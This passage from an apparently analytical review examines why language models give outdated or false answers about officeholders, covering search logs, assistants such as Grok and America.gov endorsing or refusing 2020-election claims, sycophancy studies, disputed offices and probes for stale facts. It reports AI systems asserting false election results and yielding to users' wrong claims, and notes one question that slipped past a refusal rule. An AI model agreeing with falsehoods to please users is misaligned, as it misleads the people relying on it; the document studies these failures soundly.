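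*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this step with questions that require several linked facts, such as where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born. A model that still takes Rishi Sunak to be prime minister will look for the wrong spouse. The researchers first identified which necessary facts each model lacked, then put those facts in its input. They counted how often the final answer was right, and how often the reasoning also included every necessary fact.

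| Model | Right answer, without and with the facts | Right answer and complete reasoning, without and with the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 33% / 34% | 13% / 13% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 27% / 92% | 10% / 78% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50% / 94% | 23% / 71% |

The two stronger models used the new facts well. The paper's main warning, that supplying correct facts can make reasoning worse, comes mostly from its programming and mathematics tasks and from other ways of supplying the facts. For the questions with linked facts, adding them to the input never lowered a model's score. But Llama barely improved, so a model may not use the right facts even when they are in its input.

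Irrelevant facts made the task harder for some models. When the input combined the missing facts from all 500 questions, Qwen-3 8B's score for complete reasoning fell from 78% to 52%, while GPT-4.1-mini's stayed at 71%. Once a model had missed one fact, it also often missed the later ones that depended on it.

Some answers were correct even though the model relied on the wrong person. Feng and colleagues note that a model may use a former president and still be right because the current one shares the relevant attribute. For instance, a model that took Boris Johnson to be the British prime minister in 2023 would still name the right governing party, because Johnson and Sunak are both Conservatives. Such luck doesn't explain all of the lower scores for complete reasoning, because a model could also lose the point by leaving an obvious step out of its written reasoning.

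In real conversations, too, the parts of an answer that come from memory tend to be less accurate. Amani and colleagues rated individual claims in answers that followed a search. For ChatGPT, claims supported by the cited page averaged 3.47 out of 5 for factuality, while claims not supported by any search result averaged 2.84. The unsupported claims were also less accurate on Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. A link next to the chancellor's name is therefore little evidence that the next sentence is reliable.

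### What the search log can show

In the audit by public broadcasters, assistants with search named Scholz as chancellor after Merz had taken office. An evaluator cannot tell the cause of such an error from the answer alone and needs the search log, which records the queries, the results and the pages that the model opened.

| Record in the log | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| No search | Routing, or the model's own decision | Ask again and request a search |
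| A search, but no result with Merz as chancellor | The query or the search engine | Look for an old name or year in the query |
| A result with Merz as chancellor, but "Scholz" in the answer | The model's use of the evidence | Repeat the question with only that page |
| "Merz" in the answer, but details from Scholz's government | Stored knowledge or an old page | Compare each detail with the pages |

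Hu and colleagues automated a similar procedure. Their program first checks whether the search returned the necessary evidence. If it did not, another language model judges whether the queries were adequate. The program then asks the original model to answer again with only the correct documents. If the model still fails, the problem is how it interprets the evidence. If it succeeds, the program adds the other search results back, and if the model then fails, those results distracted it. The program's diagnoses closely matched those of human reviewers.

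The evaluator first has to check that the expected answer is still correct. Of the errors the researchers found in their reference answers, 76% arose because the right answer had since changed.

Hu and colleagues found that most failures by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro occurred after the search had found the necessary evidence. Kale instead blamed mainly queries and sources. The findings could differ because Kale asked simple questions and allowed two searches, while Hu and colleagues used hard questions and let the models search repeatedly. Kale also had less evidence for the diagnosis, because the built-in search tools did not show the ranked results or which of them the model had used. Neither study establishes which step fails most often when people ask who holds an office.

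Outsiders often cannot get complete logs of a model's searches. Amani and colleagues obtained records from conversations that users had exported. For most platforms, these included search queries and results, but DeepSeek's left out the queries. Pathirage and Srijomkwan could not reliably tell when Gemini 2.5 Flash had searched, because their detection code was faulty and they had not saved the raw responses.

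The cited page can partly replace a search log. When Walters and colleagues asked for sources, 27 of the 33 citations for stale claims led to a page that contradicted the claim. If a model names Scholz and links to a page that names Merz, the search probably found the right source and the model misused it, although the snippet it received may have been older than the page.

The published accounts of the first answers about Maduro include no search log. ChatGPT may have answered without searching, as the Tow Center believes, or it may have searched and dismissed what it found, as happened in Republic World's test.

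## Do models endorse false claims about elections settled before their cutoff?

When an assistant gets a recent event such as Maduro's capture wrong, its training text may be too old. That cannot be the reason if a model with a June 2026 cutoff says Trump won the US presidential election of November 2020. Joe Biden won by 306 electoral votes to 232, the result has not changed, and the model has trained on more than five years of text written since.

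Old elections are therefore a useful control for stale knowledge, but a wrong answer about one can still have several other causes. The same five years of text include many statements from people who believe that Trump won. A model may also copy the claim from a web page, follow a developer's instruction or go along with the user. Testing a second old election that nobody seriously contests, such as Germany's in 2021, would help. A model that gets only the American election wrong has probably picked up the false claim, while one that gets both wrong may just be poor at answering questions about elections.

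### Assistants that gave a false answer

In August 2022, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that searched the internet and learned from its conversations. Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* posted screenshots in which it claimed that Trump was still president. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reports that the bot also repeated claims denying the election result. Trump had been president until January 2021, so the claim that he still was could have come from an old page or old training text. Outdated information clearly doesn't explain the denials. The bot also gave conflicting opinions of Trump in different conversations, which doesn't suggest a settled position.

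An error by Amazon's voice assistant Alexa in October 2023 is easier to trace. According to *Alexa Says That Trump Won in 2020*, Alexa answered that the 2020 election was "stolen by a massive amount of election fraud" and cited the video platform Rumble. It took another claim, about fraud in big cities, from the newsletter platform Substack. These answers are evidence of which sources Amazon let Alexa use, but very weak evidence of anything a model had stored.

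The clearest recent case is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In November 2025, it told a user on X, "I believe Donald Trump won the 2020 election." *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot falsely claims Trump won* (Claridge, 2025) quotes the rest of the reply, which listed vote spikes, poor control of postal ballots and discrepancies in partial audits, and concluded that this evidence "suggests the certified results were compromised in key states".

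Grok's reply mentions the certified results and rejects them, so the official outcome was available to the model, either in its weights or through search. But to endorse a claim, a model must also make it consistently, and the evidence that Grok does is poor. When Claridge's magazine, *Holyrood*, asked who won in 2020, Grok named Biden and listed sources. Claridge also does not give the prompt for the reply that rejected the results, and a leading question could have produced it.

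Grok's reply to *Holyrood* described the false claim as "a brief glitch or anomaly" and included the explanation that hostile prompts can trick the model into playing a role. Both explanations are weak evidence of what happened, because a model generates an account of its past behaviour in the same way as any other text, usually without a record of that behaviour.

The developer's instructions may also have contributed. In July 2025, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and Grok then posted antisemitic comments. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concludes that Grok's training, including how xAI tells it to respond, and the material it draws on probably both contributed. The same instruction may no longer have been in force in November, but the July case means that an evaluator who finds a false claim in a product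 cannot assume it comes from the weights.

### Assistants that would not answer

In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini declined to answer who had won the 2020 election. The Decoder's *Google and Microsoft (rightly) lack confidence in their AI chatbots* reports that both chatbots also withheld the results of other elections, and that Google said this was a worldwide rule for Gemini. Because the rule also covers undisputed elections, Gemini's refusal gives no reason to think that it lacked the 2020 result or rejected it.

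The US government's assistant was less consistent. The Trump administration launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a guide to federal information and services, using Grok and Google's Gemini. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the assistant first answered that official sources did not show enough fraud to change the outcome of the 2020 election. While Trump was still speaking at the launch event, it began to reply that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

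The next morning, a reporter for the news site Axios asked who had won in 2020. The assistant replied, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." When a colleague in Arkansas asked, it answered that Biden had won and gave the electoral vote count. By the time Axios published its article that afternoon, the assistant was also answering "Biden" for the reporter, according to Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*.

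Fortune blamed the White House for the refusals in its headline. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) says it is unclear whether the administration had changed the settings, and notes that the assistant still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Axios several harmless explanations. The question may be close to the limit of what the models treat as too political, so whether they answer it varies by chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle it differently, and the site can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be the cause but added that the site's safeguards might be pushing answers towards the president's views. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right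 without seeing the site's configuration.

Whatever the cause, the refusals are not evidence of a false belief. The same question produced both "Biden" and a refusal within a few hours, and nobody retrains a model between morning and afternoon. Bayes' rule gives the same result in general. To learn from a refusal whether a model has stored Biden or Trump as the winner, an evaluator needs the ratio

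P(refusal | stored Biden) / P(refusal | stored Trump).

If a filter blocks every question about elections, both probabilities are 1 and the refusal leaves the odds unchanged. The filter would block the question regardless of whether the model's training text ended in 2019 or 2026, so a refusal is no evidence of outdated knowledge either. The same reasoning applies to the refusal by Google's AI Mode. A refusal is evidence about the rules a company or government has set, but it can still mislead users, who may think the result is in doubt.

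A different question can sometimes get past such a rule. When the Associated Press asked America.gov whether Trump could run in 2028, it answered that he had already been elected twice, in 2016 and 2024, which implies that he did not win in 2020.

America.gov also called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, although Trump had signed an order in 2025 to rebrand the department as the Department of War. The models may have relied on older text, or they may have used the department's legal name, which an executive order can't change by itself. Older text could therefore explain this answer, but it can't explain a false claim about the 2020 election, which was settled years earlier.

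### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

A model can know the right result and still agree with a user who asserts the wrong one, which researchers call sycophancy. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) defines sycophancy strictly, as agreement with a claim that the model knows to be false. It uses only facts that a model judges correctly, since otherwise the model might agree simply because it doesn't know the answer.

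Two studies of German politics test something close to a false election claim. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, used the positions that parties had declared on 38 policy claims before the 2024 European election. They first asked models directly whether a party held a position, then asked loaded questions, which take a false claim for granted. One loaded question was whether voters resented the fact that the far-right AfD does not favour permanent border controls. The AfD does favour them, so a good answer has to reject the premise.

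Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) tested cruder false claims in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*. Their 1,104 prompts presupposed that a party leader had given a speech, a language course or a magic show at another party's conference. In both studies, human annotators judged whether each response accepted the premise, rejected it or left the matter unclear.

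| Model | False party positions: accepted / rejected | Invented appearances: accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% / 38% | 10% / 84% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31% / 21% | 50% / 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% / 10% | 92% / 2% |

GPT-4o did far better on the inventions, while the two small models accepted them even more often than the false positions. Missing knowledge explained part of the difficulty with party positions. Where GPT-4o had answered at most one of six direct questions correctly, it accepted the false premise in all three attempts for 85% of the loaded questions. But even where it had answered all six correctly, it rejected the premise every time for only 53% of the loaded questions.

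GPT-4o also tended to say yes. It answered 90% of direct questions correctly when the right answer was "yes" and 64% when it was "no". An evaluator who asks only "Did Trump win in 2020?" could mistake this habit for a false belief. Also asking "Did Biden win in 2020?" would reveal the habit, because the model would say yes to both.

A model can also reject a false claim without knowing what happened. In one example, GPT-4o denied that the Social Democrat Lars Klingbeil had spoken at a conference of the Christian Democrats, and noted that politicians seldom address a rival party's conference. The answer was right, but a model that reasoned this way would also reject true reports of unusual events, such as Maduro's capture.

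These models date from 2024, and some of the party positions may have been newer than their training text. The 2020 result is older and much better known than any party's position on border controls, so it should be easier for models to defend. Neither study tested an election result, so we don't know how much easier.

In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) asked seven chat systems leading and neutral questions about nine conspiracy theories in November 2024. One question asked why Trump and Musk had been able to get away with rigging that month's election. Safeguards differed markedly between systems and between theories. But the election was only days old, so a system without search had no record of it, and a bad answer could have come from missing information. A similar leading question about the 2020 election would avoid this problem. An evaluator could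 first check that a current model names Biden as the winner when asked neutrally, then ask it, "How did officials manage to overturn Trump's 2020 victory?"

### What pressure can and cannot reveal

In other experiments, the user states a wrong answer openly. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that when a user gave a wrong opinion without any argument, models agreed 63.7% of the time on average. Rates ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%, and the user's claimed level of expertise made almost no difference.

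*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counted only exam questions that a model still answered correctly after the researchers swapped the answer options. For Llama-3.1-8B, at least one wrong opinion from the user changed the answer to 32.8% of these questions, and an objection that offered no alternative changed 38.6%. Objections of the second kind changed 10.7% of answers for Mistral-7B and 0.8% for Gemma-2-9B. Such an objection gives no reason to favor another answer, so the answer Llama switches to is poor evidence of what it has stored.

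The number of objections matters too. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) includes a conversation about the myth that swimming after a meal causes dangerous cramps. The model corrected the myth and held its position through three objections, but gave way on the fifth turn. A test with only two objections would have missed this change.

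Models might give way to any claim in their input, whether it comes from the user or another source. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes an experiment to distinguish this from deference to the user. The experiment adds the same wrong statement to a question but attributes it to different sources, then has the user and an outside source back different wrong answers. If all sources sway models equally, a user who insists that Trump won in 2020 poses much the same problem as a web page that makes the claim.

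Sycophancy also makes corrections harder to interpret. If a model claims that Trump won in 2020 and switches to Biden when the user objects, it may have recognised its error, or it may just be agreeing again. Keeping a false claim after the user objects is better evidence of endorsement than abandoning a true answer, because the model has resisted the pressure to agree. No published account of Grok's reply includes a test of whether it would keep its claim after an objection.

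### When an office has more than one claimant

The 2020 election is a good control because the institutions that could settle it agreed on the result. Audits and recounts found no significant fraud, and Trump's own administration called the election clean. Other contests for power have no such agreement. After Venezuela's presidential election of July 2024, the electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing a detailed count. The opposition published tally sheets that showed its candidate, Edmundo González, far ahead. Maduro stayed in power until the US captured him in January 2026, and Vice-President Delcy Rodríguez then took over.

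"Who is the president of Venezuela?" can mean at least three things.

| Question | March 2025 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who exercises the office? | Maduro | Rodríguez |
| Who has the legal claim? | Disputed between Maduro and González | Disputed, because some jurists say Rodríguez's time has run out |
| Whom do other states recognise? | Maduro in Russia and China; the US had recognised González as the election winner | The US has called Rodríguez's government "interim" |

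The legal dispute about Rodríguez is partly about how long she may stay in office. Lombardi, in *Delcy Rodríguez como encargada del régimen acentúa la crisis institucional en Venezuela*, cites jurists who hold that an acting president must leave after 180 days and that elections must follow. That period ended in early July 2026. In late October, Rodríguez promised elections but set no date, according to MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026).

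Even Rodríguez's title varies between sources. Infobae's *El chavismo dejó de identificar a Delcy Rodríguez como "encargada"* (2026) reported in August that the governing movement had stopped calling her "acting" president. On 18 November, the broadcaster teleSUR's *Presidenta (E) de Venezuela Delcy Rodríguez regresa al país* (Gomez, 2026) still used "Presidenta (E)", short for *encargada*, or acting. Eleven days later, Venezuelan state radio's *Internacionalista Christian Rodríguez respalda el liderazgo de la presidenta Delcy Rodríguez* (Lugo, 2026) used plain "presidenta". A model that searches can find recent support for either title.

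The notation *a*(*t*), which gives every office one holder at each date, needs a second input for the criterion in such cases, as in *a*(*t*, power) or *a*(*t*, recognised by the US). *Ontological Foundations of State Sovereignty* (2025) similarly ties sovereignty to documented acts in which one state recognises another, so that conflicting claims can coexist and differ in weight. "The US recognises González as the winner" can then be a true, dated fact even though another government recognises Maduro.

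The criterion for holding power affects how an evaluator classifies errors. If a model names Maduro in December 2026, its answer is stale if the question is who exercises power. If it names González, a procedure that checks names against a list of past holders would label the answer a confabulation, because González never governed. But the same answer could be well founded if the user was asking who has the legal claim.

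### One name or an account of the dispute?

Assistants have good reason to answer with one name. Most people who ask who the president is want to know who runs the government, and observers can usually establish that even when they disagree about the law. A short answer is also easier to check. And if any rival claim made an office disputed, an assistant would have to call the 2020 US election disputed, even though the rival claim is false.

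On the other hand, if a model gives a single name, the user may think a question is settled when courts and governments have not settled it. This matters to someone who needs to know which government can sign a contract or whose ambassador to contact. The user can't tell which criterion the model applied, and the model may not have applied any consistently.

Studies of territorial disputes suggest a model's answer can depend on the language of the question. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) asked GPT-4o about the Spratly Islands, which six countries dispute. Given no documents, GPT-4o named Vietnam when asked in English, Malay, Tagalog or Vietnamese, and China when asked in Chinese. In two of the tests with retrieved documents, its answer in Chinese changed to Vietnam, although most of the documents were neutral. *This Land is {Your, My} Land*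 (2023) found a similar effect for the Golan Heights. Asked plainly in Hebrew or Arabic, the model named Israel and added that other countries recognise the area as Syrian. Under three other kinds of instruction, it named Israel in Hebrew and Syria in Arabic.

Models often report disagreement. *Same question, different history* (2026) examined 75,896 answers from 11 models about who deserves credit for something that several parties claim. Of these answers, 60.5% presented the matter as fully contested, 34.9% put one claimant first but mentioned a rival, and only 4.6% gave a single name as settled fact. Answers that mentioned the dispute were still not neutral, because the language of the question affected which claimant the models emphasised.

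Some models decline here too. *Echoes of Power* (2025) compared models' answers to the question of whether Taiwan belongs to China. One model described the competing claims, while DeepSeek replied that it was not sure how to approach such questions and suggested talking about mathematics or coding. The paper calls this explicit bias. A pattern of refusals on subjects sensitive for one government can reveal a developer's policy, but it does not show which claim the model would otherwise support.

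These studies concern territory and credit, and models may treat questions about presidents differently. For Venezuela, a good answer could name Delcy Rodríguez, who has governed as acting president since January 2026, and briefly add that some jurists argue her mandate has expired. An evaluator testing for outdated knowledge should ask who currently exercises the powers of the presidency, because a wrong answer to that question need not reflect a position in the legal dispute.

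## Can stale knowledge be detected inside the model?

If outdated answers left a recognisable pattern in a model's activations, a developer could flag them without checking who holds each office. Two studies from 2026 looked for such patterns and reached apparently opposite results.

Both used linear probes. A linear probe is a formula that turns the activations at one point in a model, a list of a few thousand numbers *h*₁ to *hₙ*, into a single score:

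score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *wₙhₙ* + *b*.

Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to examples with known labels, such as "changed" and "unchanged", then test the formula on new examples. The language model itself stays the same.

Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how common positives are, so a detector with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when positives are rare.

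### A probe for facts that have changed

Elbadry and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a fact had changed since a model's cutoff. A fact counted as changed if the correct officeholder for the year in the question took office after the cutoff. They used their 3,511 questions, which cover 1,342 facts, and six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The probes took as input the activations at the first token of the model's answer. The researchers trained them on four fifths of the facts and tested them on the rest, so no office appeared in both sets.

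A probe could score well just by recognising the year in the question, because a question about 2015, for example, cannot concern a changed fact for a model with a 2022 cutoff. The researchers therefore repeated the training and testing using only years after each model's cutoff. They also trained a second probe to separate two kinds of wrong answer about changed facts: confabulations and the names of people who had left office before the cutoff.

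| Model | Cutoff | Changed facts, all years | Changed facts, only years after the cutoff | Former holder or confabulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | September 2022 | 0.975 | 0.951 | 0.965 |
| Mistral-7B | September 2023 | 0.973 | 0.929 | 0.990 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | December 2023 | 0.959 | 0.932 | 0.987 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.854 | 0.889 |
| Gemma-2-9B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.825 | 0.939 |
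| Gemma-2-2B | June 2024 | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.995 |

The correction lowered the average score by 0.07. It also shifted the best-performing layer in five of the six models, by as many as 23 layers in Gemma-2-9B. The uncorrected probe had evidently relied partly on the year.

The correction does not remove the year's influence, although Elbadry and colleagues call the 0.07 an upper bound on the year's contribution. Llama-2's remaining questions cover 2023 to 2026, and an office is more likely to have changed hands by 2026 than by 2023. If each of the four years had the same number of questions and people left office at a constant rate, after four years on average, a detector that used only the year would have an AUROC of about 0.67. For the models with a June 2024 cutoff, which have two years of questions left, it would be about 0.60. The study does not report such a comparison, so the year's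 contribution to the corrected scores is unknown.

The scores in the last column are based on few answers. The whole dataset contains only 18 answers in which Qwen named a former holder of this kind, so a fifth of the data would contain about four. The 95% interval for Qwen's 0.889 runs from 0.756 to 0.978. The probe also used activations from after the model had started writing a name, so it may have detected how strongly the model associates that name with the office. Detecting that association could help identify made-up officeholders, but it does not require the model to represent time.

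### Why uncertainty measures miss stale answers

A common way to look for errors is to measure the model's uncertainty. Token entropy, for example, is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Semantic entropy compares several answers to the same question and is high when their meanings differ. Neither measure works well when the model has learned an outdated fact thoroughly. If a model is asked ten times who Germany's chancellor is and answers "Scholz" every time, the semantic entropy of those answers is zero, whether or not Scholz is still in office.

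On the questions about years after the cutoff, the measures based on the models' outputs averaged 0.49–0.54 across the six models. Three methods that use activations to estimate truth or uncertainty averaged 0.53–0.57. One of these, SAPLMA, is a small neural network normally trained to separate true statements from false ones. When Elbadry and colleagues retrained it on their labels for changed facts, its score rose from 0.53 to 0.82. Most of its disadvantage therefore came from being trained for a different task.

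Uncertainty could still be useful for finding outdated answers, despite the near-chance scores. The test used it to predict whether a fact had changed, and models are often unsure about unchanged facts too. Over the whole dataset, Llama-2 gave 279 correct answers about unchanged facts and more than 1,600 wrong ones. If the test included many of these wrong answers, high uncertainty would be common for both changed and unchanged facts.

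Comparing the answers themselves gives a more favourable result. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for names of people who had left office before the cutoff, and 2.93 for confabulations. About 31% of these outdated answers were more confident than the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected if the two groups had been equally confident. Entropy therefore helps somewhat in detecting outdated answers, but a filter set at its 80th percentile still missed 55% of them.

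Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, offer an explanation for confident errors in general. They asked models to complete factual sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model may wrongly answer "Chicago" because it has learned a strong connection between Obama and that city. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the prediction changed. If the prediction changed more than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as based on a learned association.

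Existing detection methods separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48–0.69 for a Llama model, compared with 0.86–0.93 for errors that depended little on the subject. After the researchers trained the model to decline questions it got wrong, it declined only 33% of the questions that led to these errors, compared with 82% of those that led to the other kind. They concluded that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is recalling something it learned rather than whether the answer is true.

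Cheang and colleagues did not test outdated facts separately, but an outdated answer should resemble the associated errors. For example, the link between Scholz and the chancellorship is strong and was correct in the training text. Associated errors were most common for popular subjects, at 14% of answers compared with 1% for the least popular. Confidence may therefore be least helpful for detecting outdated answers about the well-known offices that people ask about most.

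### Is it separate from uncertainty?

Elbadry and colleagues mainly claim that a model represents change independently of correctness and uncertainty. To test this, they trained a probe for each of the three and compared the probes' weights. The cosine between two lists of weights is 1 or −1 if they point along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosines between the change probe and the other two were always between −0.14 and 0.14.

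That is weaker evidence than it seems, because even two random directions are almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) also found several directions linked to whether an answer was correct, often with low cosines between them. A probe can therefore be nearly perpendicular to one measure of uncertainty and still detect another.

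Comparing the probes' scores is more informative, because it shows whether the probes rate the same questions highly. The change scores had correlations of at most 0.20 in absolute value with the uncertainty scores and at most 0.12 with the correctness scores. These low correlations support the claim that the change signal is separate, at least from the two other signals that the researchers measured.

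They then removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from the activations and retrained the change probe. Its AUROC moved by at most 0.001, and by at most 0.013 when they removed ten directions for either property. However, the first of these tests also showed almost no dependence between correctness and uncertainty, even though the scores of those two probes had correlations of up to −0.40. Activations contain so much overlapping information that a new probe can often recover a property after a few directions are removed.

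A simpler comparison did show an overlap. The researchers took the average difference in activations between changed and unchanged facts, and did the same for uncertain and confident answers. The cosine similarity of the two differences ranged from 0.09 to 0.60 across models. They attribute the overlap to shared features such as unfamiliar names, which a trained probe can learn to ignore. That may be right, but the overlap also means that part of the difference between changed and unchanged facts is ordinary uncertainty.

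### What the probe could be picking up

A model whose training text ends in September 2022 cannot have stored the fact that Josh Shapiro became governor of Pennsylvania in January 2023, although the text may include polls, the election date and the fact that Tom Wolf could not run again. Anything the probe detects must come from the question or from what was known before the cutoff.

If every office had the same chance of changing hands each year, nothing available in 2022 would distinguish the offices that later changed from those that did not. Among questions about 2024, no probe could then achieve an AUROC above 0.5. Any higher score has to come from differences between offices that were visible in advance. A corrected AUROC of 0.95 would be a remarkable forecast if the offices were otherwise alike, so it is important to ask how they differed.

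One difference is turnover, which varies between the types of post in the dataset. Suppose, as an invented example, that half the questions concerned coaches, 70% of whom had changed, and half concerned owners, 10% of whom had changed. A probe that recognised only the type of post would then score about 0.81. Splitting the data by fact does not prevent this, because the probe trains on some coaches and is then tested on others.

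Models represent the difference between kinds of fact that change, such as a player's team, and kinds that do not, such as a place of birth. In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to separate the two and tested them on kinds of fact not used in training. Accuracy was at least 83% in most tests, compared with 60–64% for a classifier that used only the words of the question templates. How often the subjects appeared on Wikipedia did not explain the results. A probe for changed facts could exploit the same information, so computing its score separately for each type of post, such as coach or owner, would be a useful check.

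Gaps in the data could also make the probe look more accurate than it is. If Wikidata's volunteers don't record a change at an obscure organisation, the dataset counts the fact as unchanged. A probe that recognised obscure organisations would then appear to recognise stable ones. An error in the assumed cutoff would have a different effect, because the model might have learned about some changes that the labels place after training.

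Alternatively, the probe may pick up how much text supports an answer for the year in question. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) showed in *Fresh in memory* that activations can contain this kind of trace. They trained a small Llama model in six stages on questions about famous people, replacing the names with random strings. A probe could distinguish names from the first and last stages with more than 90% accuracy, even for names it had not been trained on. When they trained the model again on an earlier group of names, that group moved to the "recent" end of the scale. Training on a group for longer moved it further in the same direction.

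The trace that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found did not simply reflect the model's confidence, so it could help explain why a change probe and an uncertainty probe disagree. But it tracked when the model learned something, which can differ from when it happened. Developers usually mix text from many years during training, so a model can learn about events from 2015 in its last week of training.

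Support can explain why changes before a cutoff differ from changes after it, because the model was trained on text about the new holder only in the first case. It explains the corrected scores less well, because if every question is about a year after the cutoff, the model was trained on almost no text about that year for any office, whether or not its holder changed.

Elbadry and colleagues can rule out the explanation that the probe simply detects the name of any former officeholder. They compared outdated names for changed facts with outdated names for facts that had not changed since the cutoff. The second group includes "Toshiba" as the owner of the computer company Dynabook in 2020, when the right answer was Sharp. In all six models, the probe's average score was positive for the first group and negative for the second (+4.09 and −5.66 in Llama-2).

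### The same question to two models

The study's strongest experiment compares models with different cutoffs. If a post changed hands in 2023, after Llama-2's cutoff and before Gemma-2's, the same question should get a high change score in Llama-2 and a low one in Gemma-2. Across twelve pairs of models, the model with the earlier cutoff had the higher score 97.5–99.8% of the time. Turnover alone cannot explain this, because a coaching job has the same turnover whichever model is asked about it.

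Giving the models identical input does not rule out every explanation based on the input, though the researchers conclude that it does. Each model had its own probe, trained on labels based on that model's cutoff. A question about 2023 concerns a year after Llama-2's cutoff and before Gemma-2's, so their probes could assign it opposite labels based on the year alone.

The sets of questions were also surprisingly large. Llama-2 and Qwen shared 985 questions, but a single held-out fifth of the dataset would contain only about 700. Many of the questions must therefore have been about facts outside that fifth, and the probes had very likely trained on some of them with the correct labels. This may be one reason the pairs separated almost perfectly.

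A better version would use only facts that neither probe had trained on and compare questions about the same year. Another check would train Llama-2's probe on the labels for a model with a different cutoff. If the probe did just as well on those labels, it would be learning about offices and years rather than what Llama-2 had stored.

### Does the model use the signal?

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. In *When and How Long?* (2026), a probe could recover the day of the year from a model's activations while the model calculated the time between dates. Removing the probe's direction did not affect the answers, but removing a different set of directions at the same layer made performance collapse.

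Elbadry and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed or added a direction inside their models, computed as the average difference between outdated and correct answers about heads of government. Removing the direction changed none of 300 answers in Llama-2, and 8–9% in Mistral and Llama-3.1. Adding a large amount of it lowered the outdated name's score in all five models. The current holder's score rose by 4.04 in Gemma-2-9B but by only 0.03 in Llama-2.

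Adding the direction had comparable effects on other answers. In three of the five models, it made correct answers less likely and former holders more likely. The researchers conclude that the direction reflects competition between possible holders rather than staleness specifically. Reversing the direction had a different effect, but they did not compare this with the effect of a random direction of the same size. That comparison matters because random directions sometimes changed the preferred name in experiments by Hossain and colleagues.

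A probe could be useful even if the model ignores the signal. A developer could run a web search whenever the probe's score was high, much as Zhang and Choi did with predicted durations. Elbadry and colleagues say in their introduction to related work that this approach gives comparable accuracy with fewer searches, but the section they refer to contains no such experiment, so the probe's practical benefit is untested.

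### The detector that failed

Hossain and colleagues tried to detect temporal conflicts, in which a model has stored the successor but prefers the predecessor. Their probe used the model's activations on a plain question, such as "Who is the chancellor of Germany?", to predict whether the model had a conflict about that office. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.47 in the smallest model to 0.66 in Mistral.

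An earlier version of the test gave scores of 0.60–0.69, but it allowed different records about the same country or organisation to appear in both the training and the test data. When the researchers put all the records about each country, club or company in either the training data or the test data, the scores fell by 0.03 to 0.13.

Conflicts were also rare, at 2–7% of the test questions. At the main threshold, Mistral's detector flagged 146 of 1,337 questions. Only 16 of those were real conflicts, and it missed another 55. When the researchers corrected only the questions their detectors flagged, they recovered the successor in 3–8% of conflicts, compared with 32–54% when they supplied the list of conflicts themselves and applied the same correction.

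In Mistral, the probe wrongly flagged 29% of questions about heads of state and 26% of those about chief executives, compared with 6–13% for the other posts. Conflicts are also most common for these two types of post, so the probe had apparently learned to recognise the type, which helped little in finding the individual offices with a conflict.

The failure does not contradict the high scores for changed facts, because the two probes had different tasks.

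| | Probe for changed facts | Probe for temporal conflict |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Whether the right holder took office after the cutoff | Whether the model prefers the predecessor although it has stored the successor |
| Source of the labels | Lists of officeholders and the model's cutoff | The model's own scores for both names |
| Year in the question | Always | Never |
| Activations | At the start of the answer | For the question, before any answer |
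| Models | Six chat models | Four base models |
| AUROC | 0.83–0.95 | 0.47–0.66 |

The type of post and the year can help a lot in predicting whether a fact has changed, but they help much less in predicting which of two names a particular model prefers. Hossain and colleagues also had only 123 to 399 conflicts per model to train their detector on. More examples might improve it, as might using a different layer or the first token of the answer.

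The two probes are also meant to detect nearly opposite situations. A changed fact is usually a knowledge gap, whereas a temporal conflict requires the model to have learned of the new holder. Suppose Claude Haiku 4.5 has stored Merz's election and still answers "Scholz". The fact changed before the end of its training data, so a perfect probe for changed facts should give a low score, as it did for Toshiba and Dynabook. A developer who took that low score to mean the answer was current would miss the error.

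### Outdated facts and political falsehoods

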